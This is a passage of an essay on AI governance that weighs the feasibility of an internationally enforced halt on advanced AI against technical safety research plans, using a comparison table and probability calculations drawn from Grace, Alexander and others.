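Experts who call a halt impossible may be helping to make it impossible. Most of this argument comes from *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), an essay for the research group AI Impacts. Grace describes people who spent fifteen years trying to design a perfectly benevolent superintelligence, found it hard, and then dismissed stopping dangerous AI because it would mean coordinating a lot of people. She calls this a "can't do attitude" and says that if the same people had treated technical safety that way, Yudkowsky would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up.

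Grace also lists valuable technologies that governments have held back without any treaty. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year, and hardly any country has pursued human cloning. These cases show that a technology's economic value alone doesn't make its development inevitable. Most of them are weaker evidence about military rivalry, because cloning people, for example, wouldn't have given a country a military advantage.

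Grace stops short of saying that the pessimism causes the failure, but it could. If every expert who would welcome a halt left it out of their advice because they expected politicians to refuse, politicians would hear no demand for one and do nothing, and the experts would conclude that they had been right. Soares thinks something like this is happening, and told Bateman that "everybody's alarmed and nobody wants to sound alarmist".

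Suppose a halt has a 2% chance if experts keep quiet and a 6% chance if they speak up. An expert who expects silence is right to forecast 2%, but would be mistaken to treat that forecast as a reason to stay silent, because speaking up could help raise the chance to 6%.

The argument works when many people privately want something, hide it because they think they are alone, and can influence whoever decides. AI companies in 2026 came fairly close to meeting these conditions. Signatories of the July letter on pacing could see each other's names, and within seven weeks Amodei was calling for a slowdown and Altman was agreeing with him. The letter was only part of the cause, because the Hugging Face break-in had also alarmed people. According to *The AGI Awakeness valley of doom*, Grace's essay had already been followed by a large rise in support for slowing AI among people who worry about it.

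The argument fails when the people who decide have heard the demand and disagree with it. Trump and Beijing both heard Amodei's appeal and rejected it, and probably would have however hopeful researchers in California sounded. A campaigner who hides their doubts and tells a senator that a treaty is within reach will also be less believable the next year if no treaty has come.

Pessimism about research can fulfil itself in the same way. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes Yudkowsky's 2022 announcement that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". The last few words predict how much effort people will make, and a gifted student who believed them might well work on something else. Halt advocates who accuse the research prescribers of self-fulfilling pessimism therefore have to accept that the same charge applies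 to their own pessimism about research.

Experts can help the case for a halt while being honest about its chances. An expert can tell a politician, "I would support a halt that covered China, and I don't expect one." Karnofsky did roughly this in 2023. A politician who heard it from hundreds of experts would learn how many of them wanted a halt and how likely they thought it was.

### One standard for both plans

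Grace's strongest view is that people should judge technical and political plans by the same standard of ambition. The table compares both kinds of plan on the same question.

| Plan | What has to go right | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Washington and Beijing both come to want one | Official statements, mostly against |
| Halt | They find terms that the country behind will accept | Nuclear treaties, mainly from times when neither side was far behind |
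| Halt | Inspectors can check that members comply | Calculations and nuclear practice, with few of the technical devices ready |
| Halt | Members can stop cheats and holdouts | Embargoes and air strikes against weak countries, none against a superpower |
| Halt | It lasts until people can build superintelligence safely | Lifetimes of past treaties and rough estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Research | Safety methods work on systems more capable than people | Experiments on less capable systems |
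| Research | The methods are ready in time | Forecasts, which differ widely |
| Research | Developers can tell whether a system is safe | Company tests, which have sometimes been inconclusive for months |
| Research | Every developer near the frontier uses the methods | Voluntary promises, some of which companies have dropped |
| Research | Companies keep dangerous models from thieves | Expert judgement that they can't yet keep out foreign governments |

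A halt has some precedent, since rival states have signed treaties and inspectors have enforced some of them. Its most serious weakness is that both governments have indicated fairly clearly that they oppose it. Researchers can run experiments, which diplomats can't, but they have the least evidence about the systems that matter most.

It is tempting to put a probability on each row and multiply. Five steps at 60% each would give a plan

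$$0.6^5 \approx 8\%$$

This is right only if the steps are independent, and they aren't. Suppose there is a 20% chance that something frightens both governments badly, and that each of the halt's five steps then has a 95% chance. Otherwise each has about a 51% chance. The average for each step is still 60%, but the chance that all five succeed is now

$$0.2 \times 0.95^5 + 0.8 \times 0.5125^5 \approx 18\%$$

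A shared cause has more than doubled the estimated probability, but dependence between the steps can also lower it. If governments become alarmed only once AI is much more capable, inspectors may by then have to find much smaller computing clusters, so the event that makes the first step likely also makes the third harder.

Multiplying probabilities also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Grace notes that similar national rules can emerge in different countries without a central treaty, as they did for human cloning. People who prescribe research likewise don't need one particular method to work if another would do. People who doubt the danger make the same mistake in reverse. Alexander describes sceptics who chain together several guesses about how slowly AI will advance until any catastrophe seems a century away. He thinks it is hard to make such guesses honestly and end up with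 less than a 5 to 10% chance of disaster within ten years.

A low number isn't a reason to drop a plan, either, unless something better is available. The two plans also overlap, because a halt mostly buys time for research. Let $h$ be the chance of a halt, $r_1$ the chance that humanity comes through without one, and $r_2$ the chance that it comes through with one. The overall chance is

$$h\,r_2 + (1-h)\,r_1$$

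Take two people who both give a halt only a 5% chance. One thinks research would almost certainly fail without it, with $r_1$ at 2% and $r_2$ at 50%. For that person the overall chance is 4.4%, and ruling out a halt would cut it to 2%. The other puts $r_1$ at 70% and $r_2$ at 90%, so the overall chance is 71%, and ruling out a halt would cut it to 70%. They agree completely about politics. The first will probably campaign for a treaty and the second will probably do research, and each may think the other is dreaming. (The formula assumes that a failed campaign does no harm, which Karnofsky doubted.)

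Forecasts of an agreement between the United States and China also depend on what counts as an agreement. A forecaster asked whether the two countries would "agree on AI" could already answer yes because of their 2024 nuclear statement, but might give a very small chance to a verified cap on training runs before 2030. Neither answer would show how likely a cap would become if an American president wanted one, which is what someone deciding whether to prepare for a halt needs to know.

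### Which charges survive

The charge that political will is missing still stands, and halt advocates mostly accept it. Alexander's question also remains open. Halt advocates have worked out what inspectors would do in far more detail than how two unwilling governments would come to send them.

Willing governments could enforce a halt at large declared data centres for a few years, so the claim that a halt "can't be implemented" even by willing governments is too strong. The claim is much closer to the truth if the halt must cover as few as sixteen hidden chips or last eighty years. Critics who use the phrase seldom say which case they mean.

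On the other side, Miotti's complaint about adoption still stands, and Amodei has partly conceded it by asking Congress for a law that would bind every developer in the United States. A research plan that needs such a law needs votes from the same Congress that would have to support a halt. The plan requires less than a halt does and can start without China's agreement, but it would eventually need Chinese developers to be careful too. People who favor a research plan and call a halt unrealistic because politicians won't act should therefore be somewhat less confident in their own plan for the same reason.

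The remarks about jet engines, hard hats and alchemists, and Collier's word "draconian", only restate how dangerous each speaker thinks AI is. One way to recognise such a charge is to ask whether the speaker would drop it if they changed their mind about the danger. Collier probably would, if she became convinced that one system could leap ahead of everyone and that nobody would get a second try. Alexander would still want to know how the treaty gets signed, even if he changed his mind about the danger.
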